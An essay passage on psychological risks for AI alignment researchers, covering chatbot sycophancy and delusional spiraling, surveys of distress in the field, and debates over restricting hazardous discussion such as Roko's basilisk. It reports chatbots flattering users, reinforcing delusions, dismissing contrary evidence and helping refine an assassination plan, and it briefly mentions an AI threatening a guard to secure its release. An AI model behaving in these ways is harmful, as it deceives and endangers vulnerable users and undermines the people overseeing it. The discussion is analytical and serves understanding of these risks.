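6. She now trusts the theory more and the friend less, so she shows the next version only to the chatbot.

The mistake is to treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence. Say Helen starts with a 20% chance that her theory is right, which is odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that a competent reader would approve of a correct theory 80% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

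new odds = old odds × (chance of approval if right ÷ chance of approval if wrong)

so one approval multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.3 and raises her estimate to 40%. Two more independent approvals would take it to 64% and then 83%. But if the chatbot approves of correct and incorrect theories equally often, each approval multiplies her odds by 1, and she should stay at 20% however long they talk.

Knowing this may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mathematically modelled a user who applies probability theory perfectly. They found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make this user dangerously confident in a false belief. The effect persisted when the chatbot couldn't invent facts, and when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. Truthfulness alone is a weak safeguard because a chatbot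 can mention only the truths that favour the user's theory, just as Helen could have told the grant committee only about her successful tests. The model shows that a user doesn't have to be foolish or mentally ill to spiral, but it doesn't measure how often real people do.

### What the evidence shows about users in general

The popular name for the extreme cases is "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes it as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with heavy chatbot use, and notes that it is not a recognised diagnosis. Most cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought that psychosis can also include.

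Several steps in Helen's story also occur in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who believed that a chatbot was conscious and showed it articles and comments from acquaintances that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". Another user came to see a chatbot as sacred and all-knowing and believed it was developing a theory of everything.

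Elaborate language can make repetition look like progress. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, one rater first thought that GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion, but on close reading found that it was saying "the same thing over and over again" in fancy wording. Raters described some GPT-4o conversations as full of reinforcement, while GPT-5 sometimes calmed the user down and sometimes calmed the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Both are older models, so these observations may not hold for current ones, but they show that the risk depends partly on the product.

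It is much harder to show that chatbots cause psychosis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a review that found 17 possible cases, all from media reports that no clinician had validated. Clinicians have also seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania who used chatbots heavily, but someone becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of ChatGPT's users would be psychotic or manic anyway, so the estimate doesn't show how many became ill because of ChatGPT.

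A chatbot may worsen an illness it didn't cause. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses Chail, who believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of *Star Wars* villain, and planned to kill the Queen at Windsor Castle. His chatbot companion embellished these beliefs and helped him refine the plan. He was also depressed and hearing voices, so the chatbot is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Whether alignment researchers are at greater risk

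This evidence is about chatbot users in general, and alignment researchers differ from them in ways that could raise or lower the risk. Many know about sycophancy, some study it, and most have colleagues who are good at finding mistakes. But Chandra and colleagues' result suggests that knowing about sycophancy gives only partial protection. Colleagues can also find mistakes only in the ideas they see.

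Alignment theories are also unusually hard to test, because a plan for controlling an AI far more capable than any that exists can't fail in practice until someone builds that AI. If Helen thinks everyone's survival may depend on her theory, she has a reason to work on it through the night, and loss of sleep can itself contribute to psychosis.

Secrecy could make this worse. If Helen worries that her theory would help someone build a dangerous AI, she may not show it to anyone else until she is sure, which leaves the chatbot as her only source of feedback.

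Most researchers whom a chatbot persuades of a bad theory have probably just made a mistake, as researchers often do. A researcher who drops the theory when a colleague finds the flaw has lost perhaps a few weeks. Her judgment has become distorted if she has learned to discount anyone who disagrees with her.

A researcher could paste her theory into a new conversation, say that a rival wrote it, and ask for its weakest step. This may produce a useful objection, but a chatbot that tends to agree with users may just agree that the rival is wrong. She needs the chatbot to point to a specific counterexample or gap in the proof that she and a colleague can check.

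## What surveys show about how common the distress is

Jessica Taylor's psychosis and the visiting fellow's nightmares about blackmail across time were too unusual to show how most alignment researchers are doing. Surveys reach more people, and the trouble those people report is mostly milder, such as being unable to stop thinking about work in the evening. Surveys are of little use for detecting distorted judgement.

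### The 2026 survey

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation to an anonymous survey for people who worked, or had once worked, on problems such as existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and climate change. The questions covered the psychological challenges of the work and what helped. Greenberg described the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in these areas. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

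| Problem or effect | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Work at least moderately less effective as a result | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
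| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent ticked six challenges on a list, but Greenberg said that very few people seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. He thought this showed that people can struggle a good deal without having either illness. That is plausible, but people who were seriously ill may also have already left the field or been unable to fill in a survey.

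People may also tick a problem on a list even if it doesn't trouble them much. While 22% ticked fear of death (their own, a loved one's or anybody else's), only about 9% mentioned it when describing their challenges in their own words. The other figures might also be lower if people had to think of the problems themselves.

The most common problems on the list could come from any demanding job, and the one most closely tied to catastrophe ranked last. The ideas could still contribute to the distress, though. One respondent wrote that the world's problems are so large that "no amount of work registers as enough". Helen reasons the same way about her evenings, and this reasoning could keep someone from relaxing even if they never thought about dying. It isn't specific to AI, since it could equally trouble someone who works on factory farming.

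Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had improved. If their experience is common, the people who suffer most from fear of AI may be those who believe the forecasts but have no way to act on them, and a survey of people in the field would mostly miss them.

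### How far off the figures could be

Even a perfectly random sample of this size gives imprecise results. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share reporting the problem and n is the number of people who answered. Rodriguez and her colleagues put the sample at approximately 80. For the 29% who reported hopelessness or depression, the margin is therefore about 10 percentage points, and the true share could easily lie anywhere from 19% to 39%. The figures also combine people in AI safety with people in animal welfare and other causes, and the margin for any one of these groups would be wider.

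The formula assumes that everyone in the field was equally likely to answer, which is almost certainly false. Suppose that 1,200 people see the invitation and 400 of them, or 33%, are burned out. The invitation is about psychological challenges, which seem more relevant to burned-out people, so 12% of them reply, compared with 4% of the others. With 48 replies from burned-out people and 32 from the rest, the survey would show a burnout rate of 60%. The bias could also run the other way, because burned-out people might be too tired to answer another survey.

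| Who is keener to reply | Burned-out people who reply | Others who reply | Burnout rate in the survey | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned-out people | 48 of 400 | 32 of 800 | 60% | 33% |
| Neither | 27 of 400 | 53 of 800 | about 33% | 33% |
| Everyone else | 20 of 400 | 60 of 800 | 25% | 33% |

In general,

odds in the survey = true odds × (response rate of affected people ÷ response rate of others)

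The number of respondents doesn't appear in this formula, so a survey of 8,000 people with the same response pattern would still give 60%. Its margin of error would be much smaller, which might make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

These response rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The wording of the invitation gives some reason to expect an overestimate. By contrast, the form for Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) invites anyone who engages with effective altruism, "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". That wording is better, but the words "mental health" in the title will probably still attract people who have thought about their own mental health.

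*EA mental health survey results and analysis* reports an earlier survey of 303 effective altruists by Danica Willbanks. About 71% had a diagnosed mental disorder or suspected that they had one. The data couldn't show whether the movement attracts people with mental disorders or the survey did. A follow-up, the *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, deliberately sought the experiences of people who struggle with their mental health, so it can't be used to estimate how many do.

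### Estimates of lost work

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked the AI model Claude Fable 5 how much work the AI safety field loses to poor mental health. The answer was 6% to 7% of total output, with an 80% interval from about 3% to 13%. The writer only skimmed the model's reasoning and found the conclusion fairly reasonable, but guessed the real loss was larger.

Greenberg's results can't support a figure this precise. He found that 52% of respondents thought their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, but converting this into lost hours or output requires an assumption about how much they lose. If these people lose 5% of their output on average and everyone else loses nothing, the field loses 2.6%. If they lose 20%, it loses 10.4%. Both figures would halve if self-selection had doubled the share of affected people in the sample. People who feel guilty about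 never doing enough may also overestimate how much they leave undone.

It is also unclear what the field would gain by removing the distress. One commenter pointed out that the belief that the stakes are enormous causes both the stress and the effort. Someone who stopped believing it might feel better but leave the field. The estimate would be useful only if the distress could be removed without reducing motivation. That may be possible, but a survey of current workers can't show it.

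Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week* gives a much higher figure, claiming that unmet mental health needs could reduce productivity by "up to 35%". This is an upper limit for people who already have poor mental health, so it doesn't apply to the whole field. It also comes from an announcement for the group's own therapy course, which gives the group an interest in the problem looking large.

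### Other surveys of people in or near the field

An organiser in Australia and New Zealand surveyed 37 people about careers in AI safety. Only 17 worked in the field, and the other 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about feeling lonely or disconnected, 14 said they often or always felt that way and 12 said they sometimes did. About 83% reported at least sometimes experiencing negative emotions, described in the question as low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure.

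Fear of AI wasn't among the examples. Respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle (3.11 out of 5), followed by a lack of mentors (3.03). The organiser also interviewed 35 people and noticed a tinge of sadness in many of the conversations. These results suggest that trying to enter a small field from far away is discouraging, which is probably true in other fields too.

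*Screening for loneliness in representative population samples* found that 23.4% of people in two representative German samples reported some degree of loneliness, with young adults among the loneliest. The 32% in Greenberg's survey has a margin of error of about 10 points, so his respondents may be no lonelier than Germans in general.

The largest and most representative evidence on effective altruists is more positive. Most respondents to the movement's general survey in 2022 said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health, according to *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, an article by the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Answers did not differ significantly between people focused on the long-term future and people focused on present problems. If thinking about extinction were much worse for people than thinking about malaria, the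 first group should have reported worse effects.

The result is weaker evidence about distress in alignment research than it seems. Many people who care about the long-term future don't work on AI, and the survey missed people who had left the movement because of bad experiences. It also asked people how the movement had affected them, which requires guessing how they would have felt without it. The community health team has a stake in the answer, but acknowledged these problems and added that fears about existential risk may have grown since 2022.

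Very little research has been published on alignment workers themselves. *Knowing too much alone*, a 2026 forum post, says its writer had seen no study that looked specifically at distress among people in AI safety and governance, and was reasoning mostly by analogy. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, claims that they have distinctive problems. A therapist can describe such problems in detail, but can't tell how common they are from seeing only people who sought therapy.

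Surveys of opinion can't substitute for the missing data on distress. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally didn't believe that current research was on track to solve alignment. But researchers can hold that view without being distressed, just as a doctor can be pessimistic about a disease and still enjoy studying it.

### Is it the subject or the job?

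Bene, a forum commenter who doesn't work in AI safety, responded to the 2026 results by questioning whether the field is unusually harmful. Early-career academics seem to report similar rates of anxiety, imposter feelings and loneliness. Bene thought people in AI safety might prefer to think they suffer because their work is so important, when the field may just be another competitive profession with long hours and poor boundaries.

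Bene got the academic figures from a chatbot. Several of the most important are accurate, but they measure different things from Greenberg's survey. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies of 23,469 PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. For anxiety, it combined nine studies of 15,626 students and estimated 17%. Bene's list gives the correct percentages but attributes both to the nine studies.

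The 24% is better compared with Greenberg's finding that very few people seemed to have a disorder than with the 29% of his respondents who reported hopelessness or depression. Those respondents had only ticked an item on a list, while the PhD students had scored above a cutoff on a screening questionnaire, which is a much stricter test. Judging by disorders, people working on existential risk and similar problems may be healthier than PhD students. But "very few" isn't a percentage, and Greenberg may have used a stricter cutoff.

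Rates among PhD students also vary widely between studies. The depression estimates that Satinsky and colleagues combined ranged from 10% to 47%, and they calculated that a further study could plausibly find a rate between 4% and 54%. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* found 57%. Because this range is so wide, almost any rate found in AI safety would count as similar to academia's.

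Some of the apparent illness comes from the questionnaires. According to Satinsky and colleagues, they identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do, which fits the results of the interviews with the American content moderators. Satinsky and colleagues still concluded that PhD students are worse off than other young adults. Inside Higher Ed reports a 2018 study in which 39% of a group of mostly PhD students had moderate to severe depression, compared with 6% of the general population on the same scale. So many alignment researchers could be unhappy even if they are no worse off than academics.

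The figures for people thinking of leaving are somewhat easier to compare. Nature (2020) surveyed more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers worldwide, and 51% had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. Greenberg's 45% is lower, although he also counted people who had only considered cutting back. But the postdocs answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, which six in ten thought had damaged their career prospects.

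Another commenter replied to Bene that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without these pressures, the commenter argued, the prospect of catastrophe must be adding to their distress. A programme manager in the field similarly suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it harder to stop.

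Bene argued that the field does have these pressures. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time staff at self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100, and people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Bene acknowledged that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because several people can hold short fellowships one after another in the same year. Even so, temporary work appears to make up a large part of the field. Many programmes last between nine weeks and five months, after which fellows have to apply for something else. Postdoc contracts are insecure too, but they usually last for years.

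Some fellows find it hard to get a lasting post. MATS followed up 18 people five months after they finished an extension of its fellowship. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. This is a tiny group. Bene conceded that some fellowships pay well. Even so, a well-paid fellow may not know what work she will have a few months later.

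Bene is right that the commenter's argument fails if AI safety jobs are also insecure. But similar rates of distress wouldn't show that the causes are similar. Suppose insecure work adds 20 percentage points to the rate of distress in academia but only 10 in AI safety, where fear of catastrophe adds another 10. The total increase would be the same in both fields, so a survey that recorded only totals would miss the difference in causes.

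Studies of doctoral students show that ordinary causes are enough to produce most of the problems on Greenberg's list. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found more depression and anxiety among people with imposter thoughts, perfectionism, loneliness, longer working hours and poorer relationships with their supervisors. None of these factors depends on believing that the world may end. The findings are correlations, though, and depression can make someone lonely just as loneliness can make someone depressed.

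### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would start from a list of the people being studied, such as the staff of alignment organisations and everyone admitted to the main fellowships. Researchers could then see who hadn't replied and follow up with them. They would invite people to a study of working life, without mentioning mental health in the title. Everyone would complete the same screening questionnaires that researchers have given to PhD students, and clinicians would interview a random selection to see how much the questionnaires overestimate distress.

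To separate the subject from the job, the study would need people who have one without the other. Suppose it found these rates of serious distress, which are invented:

| | Permanent job | Short grant or fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 20% | 30% |
| Other machine-learning research | 10% | 20% |

Here, insecure work and alignment research each add 10 points independently of the other, so both sides of the dispute would be partly right. If the two rows were the same, the subject would make no difference. The two causes could also reinforce each other. If only the alignment researchers on short grants were doing badly, one explanation would be that spending six months looking for work is much harder for someone who expects humanity to have ten years left.

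A difference between the rows still wouldn't prove that the ideas caused the distress, because anxious people may be more likely to choose to work on alignment. The researchers would therefore need to assess people when they first applied to enter the field and follow them for several years, including those who left. This is practical on a large scale. *Surveying the experience of postdocs in the United States* describes a survey of over 6,000 postdocs in 2019 and a follow-up of 1,942 of them in 2020.

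Following the same people over time would also help show whether distress or high estimates of risk came first. In one survey of people working on existential risk, the middle half of respondents put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 between 14% and 50%. If researchers tended to become distressed soon after raising their estimates, that would suggest the ideas were causing the distress. If the distress came first and the estimates rose afterwards, low mood might be making their forecasts gloomier.

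Job security would be easier to test, because funders control it. A funder could randomly assign qualified fellows to receive either six months or two years of funding. A consistent difference in distress between the two groups a year later would then be good evidence that the length of the grant mattered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of fellows in distress from 30% to 20%, the trial would need roughly 290 people in each group. That is several times as many as answered Greenberg's survey, but recruiting them would be quite feasible in a field where at least 2,000 research fellowships were expected in 2026.

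## The arguments for and against restricting discussion

A longer grant might help a worried fellow without stopping anyone from talking. Because a restriction limits discussion, whoever imposes one should be able to show that the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes and the value of the lost discussion combined. How hard this is to show depends on the kind of restriction.

### From deletion to advice

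| Restriction | What a moderator or group does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes a text, usually along with the replies | Remember it, or post it somewhere else |
| Topic ban | Forbids further discussion on one site or in one group | Read what is already there, and talk elsewhere |
| Private discussion | Keeps the subject among chosen specialists | Specialists can look for mistakes, and everyone else has to trust them |
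| Voluntary guidelines | Asks writers to take care over how they present the subject | Ignore the advice |

In 2010 Yudkowsky used the first two together, which is harsher than using either alone. *Roko's Basilisk*, the Alignment Forum's history of the episode, describes the ban as part of a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards.

The best example of voluntary guidelines concerns s-risks, or suffering risks, which are possible futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), written on behalf of the Effective Altruism Foundation and a sister institute, asks people who try to prevent such futures to describe suffering graphically only where the description is integral to the point, and to put it in context. It says graphic passages could provoke rash decisions and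 distort readers' sense of how likely the outcome is. It prefers articles on practical ways to reduce the risk over articles on how bad the future could be, and suggests circulating riskier material privately among researchers. It doesn't ask anyone to lie, and says honesty should take priority if it conflicts with cooperation.

This advice would probably suit an easily frightened reader, but Vollmer and colleagues were mainly worried about one who expects the future to contain more bad than good, takes ideas very literally and believes in acting on his own calculations whatever anyone else thinks. Such a person might try to bring about human extinction, though they expected any attempt to fail or backfire, and they knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression. They also hoped to earn the trust of other effective altruists. The philosopher Nick Beckstead responded with *Guidelines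 for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, in which he encouraged people who write about extinction to be considerate towards those who care most about suffering. The two sets of guidelines are therefore a bargain between groups with different values, and they aren't evidence that reading about s-risks makes people ill.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge from AI developers

Some people want to restrict discussion because it could help somebody build a dangerous AI, not because it could distress readers. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's typology, lists psychological reaction hazards separately from development hazards, which arise when progress in a field gives people new capabilities. A technique for making AI models better at long-term planning might be dangerous in this way without upsetting anyone, while a detailed story about an AI torturing people might keep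 readers awake at night but teach an engineer nothing.

One writer has argued that nearly all research on AI is too risky to publish, including research meant to make AI safe. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many more people are trying to make AI more capable than are trying to align it, and they have more money.
2. An insight into how AI models work usually helps both groups.
3. What matters is whether alignment researchers succeed before the others do, so the right question is which group an insight helps more.
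4. It nearly always helps the others more, so researchers should share it only with trusted colleagues.

Step 3 is a good question, but step 4 needs evidence about particular results. Publishing a method for detecting deception helps if it saves alignment researchers a year and everyone else a month. A small field may also depend more on sharing, because each researcher has fewer colleagues nearby. The writer admitted that silence would make alignment harder to solve and that no system existed for sharing such work privately.

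Protecting readers from distress and keeping dangerous techniques from spreading are both reasons to restrict discussion, but they call for different rules. Readers may be entitled to risk their own distress, but an engineer can't accept the risk of a dangerous AI on behalf of everyone else. A rebuttal might calm a frightened reader, but it won't stop a dangerous technique from working. Secrecy about techniques can also make distress worse, as Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI suggests. Moderators who ask for silence should therefore say which danger they are concerned about, which they can usually do without revealing any details.

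The basilisk was confusing partly because it didn't fit either category. If the threat had been real, the reader would have been in danger from the AI, however calm she felt. Bostrom makes a similar point about ordinary blackmail, which can't begin until the victim learns that the blackmailer knows something. Ignorance can protect someone from a threat, but this is a reason for silence only if somebody is able and willing to carry out the threat.

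### The case for restriction

In 2010 one LessWrong user defended the ban by saying the idea had "actually hurt actual people". He found the idea silly and wouldn't have removed it from the rest of the internet, but he thought it rude to repost it on a site where it had caused suffering. This is a decent instinct, but the only well-documented case is a person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares, and they were anxious about related ideas before Roko wrote his post. (IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* credits the report of the nightmares to Yudkowsky, but Roko wrote it.) A ban couldn't have protected that person, though it might protect someone similar. People harmed by a ban are also harder to identify. A reader who stays frightened because nobody will tell her what is wrong with an argument may never mention it, so a moderator who counts only visible victims will tend to restrict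 too much.

Defenders of restriction can also argue that nobody can consent to learning an idea before knowing it, and that a reader can't unread a frightening argument. But people often consent to things they know only by description. A patient can agree to an operation without having felt the pain, and a reader could agree to read "an argument that some people find frightening, about punishment by a future AI". This works less well when even a short description contains the frightening part, as it nearly does here. Even so, a ban doesn't solve the problem of consent, because it makes the choice for all readers, including those who would have wanted to know.

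Another argument is that some ideas aren't worth knowing, so little is lost by hiding them. There is plenty of precedent for valuing ignorance, such as Bostrom's examples of keeping certain facts from juries and concealing which patients in a trial received the real drug. A LessWrong user argued that Roko's post didn't deserve protection if its argument was false, and that no informed person would want to read it if the argument was true.

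Other users objected to both halves of the dilemma. False arguments can be worth discussing because people learn from seeing where they go wrong, and one user asked whether the site should also delete posts about Pascal's wager in case someone believed it. True but upsetting information can also be worth having; otherwise, parents would be right never to tell their children about death. The dilemma also leaves out people who have already read the post and need to hear what is wrong with it.

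The remaining worry is that a harmless argument might lead somebody to a harmful one. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody can list all the variants in advance. But the same is true of every frightening idea, so it is a poor reason for a permanent ban. There is a reasonable case for a delay while somebody checks the idea, because publication can't be undone. The delay needs an end date and a person doing the checking, or years could pass without anyone learning more about the possible variants.

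### The unilateralist's curse

People who want others to hold back often appeal to a more general argument. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered situations in which any one member of a group can act for everybody. Suppose that 20 people know of a frightening argument, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each person has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If anyone who thinks it harmless publishes it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

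1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

where p is each person's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of people. With five people the chance is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. Nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless. Each of them would be right 95% of the time, but the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

Their example closest to psychological harm is news of a celebrity's suicide, which may lead to copycat deaths. Most editors might decide against running the story, but readers will still hear the news if one outlet decides the public interest matters more.

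The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. This is doubtful in a small community whose members read the same essays and eat lunch together. If the 20 people form four groups of five whose members always agree, there are only four independent judgements, and the chance of publication falls from 64% to 19%. If all 20 always agree, it is 5%. The 64% figure also assumes that people ignore each other's opinions.

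*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that sensible people take account of other people's judgements. Suppose Helen initially thinks a post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. She also thinks a careful reader will judge a harmless post harmless 60% of the time and a harmful post harmless 5% of the time. She judges this post harmless, so she puts the odds that it is harmless at 12 to 1. She then learns that three colleagues, judging separately, all thought it harmful. That would happen about 6% of the time with a harmless post and 86% of the time with a harmful one, so her odds fall to slightly worse than even. If she can't ask her colleagues, she can still reason that her decision makes a difference only if none of them would publish. The essay adds that a majority vote would work far better than this kind of private caution.

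Other people's silence is evidence only if they have considered the same question. Someone who has just invented an argument, as Roko had, learns very little from seeing that nobody has published it, so he needs to show it to a few people and ask them.

Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that the group share its reasons, take a vote or follow an existing rule about who decides. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though they don't think that would be a good rule. If people can't communicate, each person can choose to act only if she thinks a majority would approve. They also point out that the dispute may be about whether to share information. Asking people to judge a frightening argument exposes them to it, which is a reason to use a small panel of volunteers.

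The unilateralist's curse applies equally to censors. Suppose five moderators can each delete a post without the others' agreement, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless post dangerous. The chance that at least one of them deletes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If three of the five have to agree, the chance is less than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this problem to the vetoes of permanent members of the UN Security Council. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* applies it to people who review posts before publication. The curse is therefore an argument for deciding together rather than for silence. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post almost at once on his own judgement, which was as unilateral as publishing it.

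The same essay suggests that forum voting can provide a check, since readers will downvote a post that most of them recognise as harmful. One commenter replied that this is too late if the post contains somebody's home address. Voting is also a weak check on psychological harm, because the post may not bother most voters, and one that keeps five readers in a hundred awake may still score well.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people are already under heavy pressure to conform. Those who disagree risk losing friends, funding and sometimes their freedom, and many who disagreed anyway were right, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that anyone who asks for restraint should name a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues had raised the historical objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon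 Papers on the Vietnam War. They replied that people may remember the successes more readily than the failures. They also suggested that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Neither reply shows whether a modern research community has too much conformity or too little.

Their slogan for groups is "comply in action, defy in thought". This is good advice about releasing a modified mosquito, because a scientist can say what she likes about the release without carrying it out. It is harder to apply when the disputed action is talking. A vote is useful because the voters have thought separately, and they can't easily do that about an argument they aren't allowed to read or discuss.

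### The case against restriction

A ban can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Even a widely available idea can become more harmful when people pay it more attention. He also warns that able researchers may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks. A notorious ban could similarly deter academics from a field that was trying to recruit them.

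But *Spycatcher* is a biased sample, because nobody hears about the bans that work. A LessWrong user made this point in 2015, and claimed that a bot on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. If so, secrecy can keep a ban from drawing attention, but the moderator has to deceive the forum's members, and if they find out, they will have reason to wonder what else has been removed. A quiet deletion is also easier if the post's author doesn't object. Yudkowsky had little chance of one after he shouted at Roko in front of the other readers.

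A ban also makes an idea harder to refute. One defender of LessWrong's 2010 ban said he couldn't describe the idea while explaining why it was dangerous, so he was trying to persuade people who didn't know the details, which he found slow and stressful. Another user observed that such an argument could work only by appeal to authority. Moderators can reduce the problem by leaving the refutation up and deleting the rest, but this won't reassure many people if the refutation leaves out the idea itself.

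Restricting discussion may cut off an already frightened person from support as well as from a refutation. If she can't mention her fear to the people who understand it, she may be left alone with it, as Taylor says she was at MIRI. A confidential adviser could help colleagues in a research group, but would do little for a stranger who read the post before moderators removed it.

Moderators may also use harm as a pretext for restricting discussion. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* describes an occasional suspicion that people who invoked the curse were really protecting some interest group's power, but acknowledges that this might just be paranoia. One defender of the 2010 ban offered critics a fair test, which was to watch whether LessWrong or the Singularity Institute kept finding excuses to ban topics. He also told them to remember all the critical discussion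 that was left alone. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can see only what the moderators leave up. A public count of deletions, with the general reason for each, would let them judge better without revealing the contents.

Enormous stakes make it easy to find a pretext for restricting discussion. During the 2010 dispute, one user argued that a post would almost certainly not be worth keeping if it raised the chance of AI going wrong by even a trillionth of a percent. Someone replied that nobody could estimate such an effect or even tell whether it was positive or negative, since deleting posts might make the community look unhinged and hinder its work. The reply is right, because multiplying a large enough disaster by an invented probability can justify deleting or publishing anything.

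Restrictions on psychological grounds are also hard to apply fairly. In a thread about claims that might harm people prone to neuroses, another LessWrong user pointed out that religious readers would find many of the site's ordinary views deeply disturbing. He was sure that its clearer arguments could drive some of them into a serious crisis. He also thought that a post about the strangest thing an AI could tell you had probably kept a few readers awake for a night. Nobody had proposed banning this material, so he asked what kind of psychological harm was enough to justify a ban and whether there was a policy. One person replied that these were very valid points and that they had no satisfactory answer.

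Moderators could say that arguments about religion are valuable enough to justify the distress they cause, but discussion of the basilisk isn't. The ban would then rest on a judgment about value as well as harm, and they would have to defend that judgment to people who disagree. Otherwise, they would have to ban everything that causes as much distress. Salamon thought that coming to take AI seriously often disrupted people more than losing a childhood religion, so a forum that applied this rule consistently might have to stop discussing whether AI could kill everyone.

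Finally, people who want to prevent a disturbing outcome have to think about how it could happen. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of pursuing some large goal from suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose. To prevent the second kind, somebody has to work out what would lead an AI to hurt people deliberately, and whether threats would ever be worth making. That is close to what Yudkowsky told Roko not to think about. A LessWrong user later argued that the basilisk was also useful practice for anyone who might one day guard an AI. The AI could threaten to torture copies of the guard unless he released it, and a guard who first heard this argument on the job might panic.

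Private discussion among specialists would allow some of this research to continue, but choosing the specialists is difficult. If they choose one another, they may share the same blind spots, and a student who would have noticed a mistake won't know there is anything to check. Private discussion is therefore best suited to the early stages of checking an idea, when a handful of people can find the obvious flaws, and less suited to studying a whole subject permanently.

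### When a ban reduces harm

Most of these arguments are about either the number of people who meet an idea or the share of them whom it harms. Leaving aside differences in how badly people suffer,

people harmed = readers × share harmed

A ban reduces the harm only if it lowers this product. Suppose a frightening post would get 2,000 readers if moderators left it alone, and would harm 1% of them. The figures in this table are invented.

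| What the moderators do | Readers | Share harmed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the post alone | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Ban it, and the ban stays quiet | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Ban it, and the ban becomes famous | 200,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| Keep it, with a good rebuttal at the top | 2,000 | 0.4% | 8 |

In the second row, 500 people have read the post or heard about it from friends. The share harmed doubles because these people can't find a rebuttal and may take the ban as a sign that the danger is real. The ban still halves the number harmed, because 1,500 people never encounter the idea. In the third row, most readers are casual visitors who are much harder to frighten, so the share harmed falls to a tenth of the original. But there are 100 times as many readers, so the ban harms ten times as many people as the post would have harmed without it.

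The moderators don't know in advance which kind of ban they will get. If q is the chance that it becomes famous, they should expect it to harm

10 × (1 − q) + 200 × q

people. This is less than 20 only if q is below about 5%. With these figures, a moderator would have to be at least 95% sure that the ban would stay quiet, which would be a bold forecast about an angry author and a forum full of curious people.

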